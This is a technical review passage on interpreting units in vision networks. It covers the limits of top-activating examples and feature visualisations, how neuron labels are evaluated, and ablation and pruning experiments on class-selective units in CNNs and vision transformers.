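Consider an invented unit and a dataset with 5,000 dogs and 45,000 other images.

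| Response | Dogs | Other images | Share of the unit's total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 150 | 450 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 500 | 4,500 | 76.4% |
| 0 | 4,341 | 40,049 | 0% |

The ten images that activate the neuron most strongly make it look more selective for dogs than it is. Nine of them show dogs, but 86% of its total activity comes from images of other things, and 87% of the dog images don't activate it at all. Dogs make up about 12% of the images that do activate it, hardly more than their 10% share of the dataset.

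The images that activate a unit most strongly can suggest a preference even when its average responses show none. Suppose a unit's responses follow a bell curve with the same mean for dogs and for other images, but with a standard deviation 40% larger for dogs. In the same dataset, we would again expect about nine of the ten strongest images to be dogs. Dogs would also produce most of the lowest responses, which researchers seldom look at.

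Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend showing where examples lie in the distribution of a unit's responses. A simple way is to show images from every part of the range. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a labelling method, similarly divides a neuron's range into five bands and describes each one separately.

#### Different datasets, different meanings

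The images that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on which images the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. In any one of these datasets alone, the neuron would have seemed to have a clear meaning.

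The researchers then examined 25 random neurons, mixing in random sets of sentences so that they couldn't tell which sets were which. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 14% of the random sets. Yet across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions in the same space looked just as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of cases.

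Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. Nearby sentences in this space also tend to be similar, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction usually have something in common. These "neurons" are coordinates of the token vector, so their closest equivalent in a vision transformer is an output channel rather than a hidden neuron. But the researchers' advice to test every interpretation on several datasets applies to hidden neurons too.

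ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals, and gravel isn't one of them, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the gravel neuron most strongly will usually show gravel together with something else. A dataset of surface photographs would show much more directly what the neuron responds to.

### Images constructed to excite a unit

An image constructed from noise to activate a neuron doesn't depend on which photographs are in a dataset. In principle, it could also show whether the neuron responds to one feature or another when the two always appear together in photographs, such as a dog's eyes and its face. But it is even more extreme than the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, because it shows only what produces the highest response the procedure can reach.

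In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that such an image can have little to do with a unit's ordinary behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, a convolutional network, to detect whether the input was a photograph or a constructed image. A unit with this circuit still responded to feathers in photographs, but for constructed images it behaved like a different unit that responds to doughnuts, so the procedure produced a picture of a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

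Training is unlikely to produce that exact circuit, so they also tested the network without it. Each unit in the last layer stands for a known class, so they could compare the image constructed for a class with photographs of that class. If the network processed both in the same way, the two should activate similar units in earlier layers. Through about the first two thirds of the network, however, the activations for the constructed image were no more similar to those for photographs of its class than the activations for photographs of different classes are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third.

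Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest responses isn't enough to predict its response to any other input. For every unit, there is another with the same two extremes that responds quite differently to inputs in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using constructed images to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it, and always alongside other methods. Ghiasi and colleagues, for example, also used real photographs.

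#### What people learn from these images

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether images constructed to activate a unit help people identify what drives it. They took photographs that strongly activated units of Inception-V1 and made two versions of each, with a square covering a different part in each version. Participants chose which version activated the unit more. Some first saw nine constructed images for the unit, some saw the nine photographs that activated it most, and some saw no examples.

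Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 60% of the time without examples, and about 67% with either constructed images or the strongest photographs. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gave 63%, so both kinds of image helped only a little. Earlier, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) had found that the strongest photographs helped more than constructed images when people predicted which of two different photographs activated a unit more. That task is easier to solve using a confounded feature. Someone who mistakes the gravel neuron for a lizard neuron will often pick the right photograph but cover the wrong part of it.

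These experiments all used convolutional networks, so the exact figures may differ for vision transformers.

### Checking whether a label fits

Automatic methods such as CLIP-Dissect label every unit, and these labels can be wrong in the same ways as a researcher's own interpretation. The most common check is to show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only the share of activating images that match the label, which they call recall but is precision as defined earlier. In their example, a unit fires on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The labels "animal" and "pet" would both get a perfect score, because both fit every image that activates the unit.

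Some evaluations try to correct for this by adding random images to the strongest ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 of each. Correlation, which had been the best measure on the full dataset, could no longer detect labels that were too broad. Tests on generated pictures instead favour labels that are too narrow. The gravel neuron would respond to every generated picture of "a lizard on a gravel road", so that label would score very well.

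Correlation over all images can expose the mistake. In the example with invented numbers, if 1% of all photographs show lizards, the neuron's correlation with "lizard" is only 0.16, while its correlation with "gravel" is 1. But the method can assign "gravel" only if it is a candidate label, and the ImageNet classes don't include it.

It is difficult to find out which images match a label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three people check every image for one label of one neuron would cost about $600. The raters in their trial were also wrong about 13% of the time. If only one image in a set of 1,000 contains a concept, a single rater with that error rate would mistakenly see it in about 130 of the others.

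To solve this, they showed people mainly the images most likely to affect the correlation, chosen with the help of an image–text model, and corrected the result for this uneven selection. They then combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, taking the error rate into account. These steps reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. In a comparison on two vision models, the best labels overall came from Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It did better than recent methods based on large language models, including one that generates descriptions from the images that activate a neuron most strongly.

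Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how many images a method needs before we can trust its choice of label. Suppose it chooses the label with the highest AUC from a list of $m$ candidates, using $n$ images. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true AUC of the chosen label is at most $2r$ below that of the best label on the list, where

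$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

and $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. With 20,000 candidates, 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the possible shortfall is 0.08 if each concept appears in 10% of images. If each appears in only 0.1%, it is 0.74, which guarantees almost nothing. Actual errors may be much smaller, since this too is a worst case.

Yan and colleagues also propose giving each neuron a set of possible labels instead of one. Their method draws many new datasets at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and finds the best label for each dataset. If "lizard" is the best label for some of these datasets and "gravel" for others, the set includes both. The set shows how much the label depends on the sample of images, but resampling can't remove a confound that runs through the whole collection. If every lizard in the collection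 sits on gravel and nothing else does, the two labels will fit equally well in every new dataset.

### Giving the neuron the right name

A neuron that responds to gravel can still help a model recognise lizards. With the invented numbers above, 5.7% of photographs with gravel show a lizard, compared with 0.45% of those without. A lizard is therefore about 13 times as likely in a photograph with gravel, and the model could combine this with evidence about scales or a tail.

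A researcher who calls the neuron a "gravel neuron" rather than a "lizard neuron" will correctly predict that it responds to an empty gravel road but not to a lizard on a leaf. If the model relies on the neuron, the researcher can also use the correct name to guess which mistakes to look for, such as missing lizards on leaves or labelling toads on gravel as lizards.

Yan and colleagues give a medical example in which a neuron's label matters more. They imagine a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays using a neuron labelled "lung opacity", although the neuron responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Doctors who relied on this label would believe that the model had found something in the lungs, whereas an accurate label would let them see that the model may fail on X-rays from other hospitals.

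## Does a network need its class-selective units? What experiments on convolutional networks showed

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers disputed whether convolutional networks need their class-selective units. Their experiments suggest that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes, but that a network can learn to classify about as well with much less selectivity than it would normally develop.

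In these studies, a unit is usually a feature map, which is the output of one convolutional filter at every position in the image. Ablating a unit sets the entire map to zero.

### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network for MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They computed each unit's class selectivity index, set its output to zero for all test images, and measured how much the loss rose. The loss measures error and rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label.

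In the MNIST network, a unit's class selectivity index barely correlated with how much the loss rose when the unit was removed (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. The ImageNet network didn't depend more on its selective units either.

The CIFAR-10 figure partly reflects depth. Selectivity rose from layer to layer, while ablation did the most damage in early layers, so pooling the layers would tend to produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When the researchers analysed the layers separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers but none in the later ones.

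Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. It fell faster in networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than in networks trained on correct ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which lowers selectivity, also made networks more robust to losing units, so the researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. This was a guess, because batch normalisation changes much else about training. They had measured selectivity only for classes, and noted that selectivity for features might work differently.

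### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding about overall accuracy but argued that this measure hides damage to particular classes. In a network with 365 classes, if accuracy on one class falls from 50% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 percentage points.

Researchers trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one unit at a time and measured the accuracy for each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy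 for the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in that layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

The class selectivity index predicted this kind of damage better, as removing units with a higher index tended to cause a larger drop in the class that suffered most. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using the unit's selectivity for every class. After training on three copies of AlexNet, the classifier was right for 38% of the units in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for guessing at random among the 365 classes.

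They also tested whether removing a random direction in a layer's activation space would do as much damage as removing a unit. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit did, so the original axes, each of which corresponds to one unit, are especially important for individual classes in these networks.

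The largest drop among hundreds of classes can still exaggerate a unit's importance, because some class always comes out worst. Suppose removing a unit makes the network newly wrong on 2% of images and newly right on another 2%, regardless of class. Overall accuracy would stay the same, but with 200 test images per Places class, we would expect the worst class to lose about 4 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, we would expect a loss of about 10. Chance could therefore explain a loss of 10 points on ImageNet, but it can't plausibly explain the losses of 23 and 50 points on Places.

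Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that a unit's selectivity had a statistically significant but weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, with the largest drop in accuracy for any one class when the unit was removed. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos add that the class that lost accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' experiments wasn't always the one the unit responded to most.

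### Why removing one unit can't settle the question

A unit can seem unimportant when we remove it alone, because another unit carries the same information. Suppose a network labels a picture "bus" when its bus score is above 1, and two units each add 1.5 to that score when they detect a bus. If we remove only one of them, the score is still 1.5 and the network still gets the answer right, but removing both lowers the score to 0 and the network misses the bus.

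A network's redundancy depends on how it was trained. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of their units switched off could later lose about the same share with little drop in accuracy on their training images. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one unit there did much less damage to individual classes, but removing one from the layer before did more.

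Removing several units at once partly overcomes this redundancy. For each Places class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit would reduce the accuracy for that class most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. This shows that each class depended heavily on a few units. But the researchers chose those units for the damage their removal caused, so the experiment doesn't show that the units were selective. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger, who agreed that selectivity didn't predict the importance of single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

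Ablation can also make selectivity look more necessary than it is. The later layers of AlexNet learned to use the bed unit's signal during training, and removing the unit takes that signal away. If training had prevented any unit from responding mainly to beds, the network might have learned to recognise bedrooms from twenty units that each responded partly to beds. A large drop in accuracy shows that this network uses the unit, but not that an accurate network has to develop one like it. Researchers have to change selectivity during training to find that out.

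### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos did this in 2020 by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean class selectivity index, averaged first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so every layer counts equally. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training suppresses it; a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. The further $\alpha$ is from zero, the stronger the effect. With $\alpha = -1$, for instance, reducing the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13.

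They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective because each one stands for a class. They trained 20 copies of a network for each value of $\alpha$, using ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results of suppressing selectivity.

| Network | Mean index without the term | Mean index with suppression | Effect on test accuracy |
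|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | fell by about 1 point |

Promoting selectivity did much more harm. The accuracy of ResNet18 fell significantly even at the smallest positive value of $\alpha$ that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and by $\alpha = 5$ it had dropped to about 25%. In ResNet20, promoting selectivity also produced many "dead" units that never activated. They therefore repeated the experiment with a version of ReLU that lets part of each negative value through. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed.

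#### Whether the selectivity was really gone

A network could lower its class selectivity index without losing any class information, either by raising each unit's baseline activation or by moving the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

Two of the researchers' checks make these explanations unlikely. In the first, they measured each unit's precision for the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. Precision also fell when they suppressed selectivity, and a higher baseline wouldn't have affected it. In the second, they searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest mean selectivity index, after subtracting the lowest value along each new axis. On average, this maximum also fell as they made the suppression stronger, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved into combinations of units.

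In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This makes sense because the output layer computes each class's score by combining the units before it. These networks could work without much of the selectivity in single units, but they still needed directions that separated the classes.

The effect of suppression also depended on which layers it was applied to. When Leavitt and Morcos suppressed class selectivity only in the first three layers, accuracy improved in ResNet18 and barely changed in ResNet20. When they suppressed it only in the last three, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point at best in ResNet18 and fell in ResNet20.

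Selectivity could be useful for more than accuracy on ordinary test images. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises a later study by Leavitt and Morcos in which suppressing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images. Promoting selectivity could make them more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer.

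### When selectivity appears during training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, studied training to find out why convolutional networks develop class selectivity if they can do without so much of it. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through all the training images) and computed the class selectivity index after each epoch.

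The mean index rose sharply in all four of ResNet-50's main groups of layers during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three groups and settled at roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but it stayed at about 0.7 in the last group.

Ranadive and colleagues also removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more damage in the early epochs than later, but the pattern in the second group was less clear. Even in the early epochs, removing random units from these three groups did more damage overall than removing the most selective ones. In the last group, removing the most selective units was worse than removing random ones throughout training.

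They then used Leavitt and Morcos's term to suppress selectivity in the first three groups, with $\alpha = -20$.

| When they suppressed selectivity | Accuracy compared with normal training |
|---|---|
| From the start, without stopping | clearly lower, with no full recovery after 60 epochs |
| Only during the first four epochs | lower at first, but caught up by epoch 20 |
| From epoch 5 onward | almost the same |

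Starting suppression at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 gave much the same result as starting at epoch 5, so only the first epoch seemed critical. The effect of timing also depended on the strength of the suppression. At $\alpha = -1$, it made little difference whether suppression began at the start or at epoch 5. Promoting selectivity during the early epochs also lowered accuracy.

Ranadive and colleagues speculate that class selectivity in early layers is left over from a shortcut the network uses at the start of training. At that stage, the network is close to linear and its early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so the ResNet's skip connections could carry a crude class signal from the early layers to the late ones. On this account, the late layers then learn something better, but the early layers remain selective. The researchers found that the similarity between layers was high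 in the first few epochs and then dropped, which fits this explanation.

The experiment gives good evidence that ResNet-50 can do without much of its early- and middle-layer selectivity after the first epoch. It gives weaker evidence that the initial rise in selectivity is essential. The network whose selectivity was suppressed for only four epochs caught up, perhaps because its selectivity rose later. Promoting selectivity was also harmful, so any strong interference at the start of training might slow learning.

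The suppression may also have affected more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index separately for each batch, the set of images a network processes before updating its weights. Their batches for Tiny ImageNet had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If they also computed the index per batch, an average batch would contain about 226 classes, with only one image for about 200 of them. The term would then mostly penalise units for responding more to one image than to another, and a network can't learn to classify images if its units respond equally to all of them.

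### What carries over to vision transformers

The argument about redundancy applies to any network, including a vision transformer. Attention can add to the redundancy by copying information about a class into many tokens. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the class token could still label most images correctly from a single patch token.

The basic ablation procedure can also be used on vision transformers. A vision transformer applies the same MLP to every token, just as a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so setting a hidden neuron to zero at all 197 tokens is the closest equivalent of removing a feature map.

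The amount of damage may be quite different, however. In a standard ResNet, each block adds its result to a running sum and then applies ReLU. Setting a channel to zero at the end of a block therefore erases everything that this block and earlier ones have added to the channel. A hidden neuron in a vision transformer adds only one vector to the token, and removing the neuron leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. This suggests that removing one usually does less damage. But its removal can also change how later blocks distribute their attention, and so affect tokens where the neuron was inactive.

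In a ResNet, ReLU acts on each channel of the running sum, which distinguishes the channels from other directions in activation space. A vision transformer applies no such non-linearity to its residual stream. Findings about selective ResNet channels are therefore a better guide to a transformer's hidden neurons than to its output channels, even though the output channels occupy a more similar place in the network.

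The early peak in selectivity might also occur in vision transformers, since they have residual connections too. But it varies even among ResNets. In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, Ranadive and colleagues saw the early rise only in the last two groups of layers.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity term on a transformer. The term would first need changes, because GELU's negative outputs can make the index negative. If a hidden neuron had a mean activation of 0.05 for its preferred class and −0.06 for the others, its index would be 0.11 / −0.01 = −11. Training against selectivity would then favor such neurons, although they still distinguish between classes. Leavitt and Morcos had a similar problem with their modified ReLU and solved it by subtracting each unit's lowest value before computing the index.

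The closest experiment on transformers is in *Learning from Emergence* (2023), which presents a method for inhibiting monosemantic neurons and tests it on BERT, a language model; Swin-Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image; and ConvGRU, a recurrent network. The models did as well as before or better. Two simpler ways of switching the neurons off worked less well, possibly because they made the networks more monosemantic. These results suggest that at least some transformers don't need all their monosemantic neurons. But monosemantic neurons needn't be class-selective, so the experiment doesn't show how well a transformer would perform with less class selectivity.

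## Do selective neurons in a vision transformer help it recognise their classes?

Removing a large group of hidden neurons that are unusually active for a class makes a vision transformer worse at recognising that class. But how strongly a neuron responds is a poor predictor of how much it matters. When researchers removed the most active hidden neuron in every layer of three ViTs trained on labelled photographs, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. A neuron's effect also depends on the vector it adds to the token and on how removing it changes what later layers compute.

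### Which classes a neuron's output supports

The classifier at the end of a ViT has one vector of weights for each class, the class embedding $e_c$. Leaving out constants and the final normalisation, the score for class $c$ is the dot product of $e_c$ with the class token. Hidden neuron $k$ adds its output vector $w_k$ to the token, scaled by the neuron's value $h_k$. At the class token in the last block, this changes the score by

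$$\Delta s_c = h_k\,(w_k \cdot e_c)$$

A neuron can be selective for a class without directly affecting that class's score. Suppose a neuron responds only to border collies, but its output vector has a dot product of 0 with the embedding for "border collie" and 0.3 with the one for "rifle". When the neuron has a value of 2, it raises the rifle score by 0.6 and leaves the collie score unchanged.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, measured how closely output vectors line up with class embeddings in seven ViTs. They scaled all the vectors to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, and recorded the best match for each class in each layer:

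$$A_c = \max_k \frac{w_k \cdot e_c}{\lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert e_c \rVert}$$

They call this the class-value agreement score, because they call output vectors "values". Taking the maximum produces a positive score even by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.07 of zero, but the best of 3,072 random directions typically reaches about 0.13.

Vilas and colleagues compared each model with a version that had random weights. In deeper blocks, the trained models scored significantly higher, and their MLPs reached higher peak scores than their attention layers. The exception was a ViT that classifies images using the average of its patch tokens instead of a class token. The researchers suspect that this model spreads its class information over many output vectors.

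They also listed the classes that best matched some output vectors in the eleventh of the twelve blocks.

| Model | Neuron | Best-matching classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 35 | rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard, holster |
| ViT-B/16 | 24 | rifle, assault rifle, revolver, bow, holster |
| ViT-B/16 | 18 | collie, border collie, kelpie, kuvasz, Eskimo dog |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
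| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

Both models have a neuron that supports several weapon classes and the holster class. Neuron 2 may have more to do with water than with any object. It is harder to explain why the catamaran class is grouped with small mammals.

None of these neurons supports just one class. This may be partly due to the classifier, because if its embeddings for "rifle" and "revolver" are similar, any output vector that matches one will also match the other. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how many neurons have such coherent lists.

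#### Whether the right neurons become active

A neuron's output vector shows what the neuron does when it is active, but not what activates it. Vilas and colleagues left open which patterns the neurons respond to, but they tested whether neurons that support the correct class become active. At each token, they took the five most active hidden neurons and checked whether the correct class was among the five best matches for any of their output vectors. Five lists of five classes cover at most 25 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so this would happen by chance for at most 2.5% of tokens.

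In the MLPs, the share of tokens that passed this test peaked in the second-to-last blocks. There it was significantly higher for images the model classified correctly than for those it misclassified, except in the model without a class token. The neurons' responses therefore correlate with correct classification, but this doesn't show that they contribute to it. For example, a clear photograph of a rifle may activate the rifle neurons and also be easy to recognise for other reasons.

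A few neurons often dominate a layer's output. In 50–70% of cases, the class that a second-to-last MLP's combined output supported most was also the top class of one of its five most active neurons.

But the formula for $\Delta s_c$ is incomplete for these blocks. A neuron in the eleventh block that is active on a patch can affect the label only if attention in the twelfth block carries its output to the class token. Attention also multiplies the token vector by a matrix that the projection onto class embeddings leaves out. An output vector that matches "rifle" may therefore no longer match it when it reaches the class token.

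### Removing the neurons for a superclass

Pruning experiments test directly whether the model uses the neurons that are most active for a class. Pochinkov and colleagues ran such an experiment on a ViT-Base model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. For each of the dataset's 20 superclasses, they ranked the hidden neurons by their activity on that superclass relative to the general mix of images. They then set enough of the highest-ranked neurons to zero to reduce accuracy on the superclass by about 50%. In a second test, they aimed for 80%.

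The inverted ranking formula in their paper, mentioned earlier, is a slip, as the original method confirms. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) divides a neuron's activity on the images that the model should no longer recognise by its activity on those it should still recognise. Two sentences in the original paper also describe the ratio the wrong way round, but its definition is correct. The superclass results support that definition too, because removing the neurons least active for fish shouldn't harm the recognition of fish in particular.

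#### Damage to related superclasses

Removing the neurons selected for one superclass also lowered accuracy on others. Insects and other invertebrates shared many of their selected neurons, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together. Removing one superclass's neurons could hurt accuracy on a second superclass more than removing the second's neurons hurt accuracy on the first.

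When Pochinkov and colleagues aimed for an 80% fall, the damage became much less selective. They suggest that the attention layers, which they left intact, still provided a strong signal for the class. To overcome that signal, they had to remove many neurons that also helped recognise other classes.

Shared neurons needn't represent anything about the animals themselves. Fish and dolphins both tend to appear in blue water, so a neuron that responds to water could be on both lists. The experiment can't distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to fins.

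Each list contained 12.5% of the hidden neurons on average, or about 4,600 of the model's 36,864. If the 20 lists didn't overlap, they could contain at most 5% each on average. Instead, the average neuron was on 2.5 lists (20 × 0.125). Even if each list were an independent random selection, 73% of neurons would be on at least two.

With this much overlap, it is unlikely that most of the neurons that matter for a superclass serve only that superclass. But the scoring method contributes to the overlap. A neuron active only for fish scores about 20, because fish make up a twentieth of the mix. A neuron equally active for fish and aquatic mammals, and inactive for everything else, scores about 10 for each and will probably be on both lists.

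The paper doesn't report what happens when the same number of random neurons is removed. The other superclasses provide a partial control, since a loss of general ability would affect them all. But some superclasses may be more fragile than others, and removing random neurons would show whether they are.

#### Overlap in an untrained network

Pochinkov and colleagues also made a list for each superclass in a network with random weights. Pairs of superclasses that shared many neurons in the trained model often shared many in the untrained one too. Training made most overlaps more moderate, and generally reduced the extreme ones more when the superclasses were more different. It also increased the overlap between some related superclasses that had shared few neurons before, such as the dataset's two groups of vehicles.

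The researchers take the similarity as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain useful parts that training refines. A simpler explanation is that neurons with random weights respond to colour and brightness, so two superclasses with similar colours would excite many of the same neurons before any training. The overlap between the lists for fish and aquatic mammals would then be poor evidence that the model had learned what these animals have in common. The new overlap between the two groups of vehicles would be better evidence of such learning.

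The researchers also grouped each block's neurons into 96 clusters by the similarity of their input weights. The neurons selected for a superclass were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained model than in the untrained one, especially in early layers. This suggests that training gives some neurons for the same superclass similar input weights.

#### Forgetting a single class

Pochinkov and Schoots obtained much cleaner results for single classes in CIFAR-100. Their method can remove hidden neurons or units in the attention layers.

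| Class removed | Accuracy on that class (%) | Accuracy on the other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 93.9 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 89.4 |
| Mushroom | 94.7 → 3.0 | 89.8 → 89.5 |

They also report that recognising birds is highly separable from recognising the other classes in ImageNet.

This may have worked better than removing superclasses because rockets look unlike most other things in CIFAR-100, whereas fish have much in common with aquatic mammals. Another possible reason is that Pochinkov and Schoots usually prune in small steps and recompute the scores after each one, since other units can take over the function of those removed.

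A model with zero accuracy on rockets no longer labels them "rocket", but it may still have information about them. If the removal lowers the rocket score by the same amount for every image, another class may always score higher, even though images of rockets still get higher rocket scores than other images do. A researcher could test this by measuring how well the rocket score separates rockets from other images.

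### Tracing one influential neuron per layer

Pochinkov and colleagues chose neurons by their activity and then measured the damage. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* instead searches for the neurons that most affect the answer for a particular image, picking one in each layer. ViT-B/16 has about $10^{42}$ such combinations, so the method chooses neurons one layer at a time. It starts with the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer, adds the second-layer neuron that gives the highest score in combination with it, and continues to the last layer.

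Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the values of the neurons chosen so far, and let $F$ be the probability that the model gives to the image's true label when these neurons are set to particular values. The joint attribution score is

$$\text{JAS} = \left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n\right)\int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha h_1, \dots, \alpha h_N)}{\partial h_l}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the chosen neurons rise together from zero to their normal values. The integral measures how sensitive the probability of the true label is to these neurons over this range. The researchers approximate the integral with 20 steps.

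The score resembles integrated gradients, a standard method that multiplies each neuron's value by its own gradient:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha h_1, \dots, \alpha h_N)}{\partial h_n}\,d\alpha = F(h_1, \dots, h_N) - F(0, \dots, 0)$$

The result is exactly the total amount the neurons add to the class probability. The joint score instead multiplies the sum of the values by the sum of the gradients, so each neuron's value also multiplies the other neurons' gradients. Suppose two neurons have values of 1 and 3 and constant gradients of 0.10 and 0.02. Together they add 1 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.16 to the probability, but their joint score is 4 × 0.12 = 0.48. A probability can change by at most 1, yet the average joint score in ViT-L/32 was 1.0086. The score is therefore useful for ranking neurons but not for measuring how much they contribute.

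#### What happened when the neurons were removed

The researchers set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their values. For comparison, they did the same with the neuron that had the highest value in each layer. The table gives the change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Highest joint score: removed | Highest joint score: doubled | Most active: removed | Most active: doubled |
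|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −2.40 | +2.04 | +0.07 | −0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | −3.81 | +3.06 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.28 | +5.02 | +0.16 | −0.86 |
| MAE-B/16 | −26.50 | +7.28 | −2.80 | −1.00 |

Removing 12 of the 36,864 neurons in ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but removing the 12 most active ones made practically no difference. A likely reason is that the most active neuron in a layer is often active for every image. It then adds much the same vector to the token whatever the image shows, which doesn't help the model tell classes apart.

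The most active neurons are therefore not necessarily class-selective. The comparison shows that a neuron that is strongly active on an image doesn't necessarily influence the image's label. To learn how much selective neurons matter, a researcher would have to remove the neurons that are much more active for the image's class than for others.

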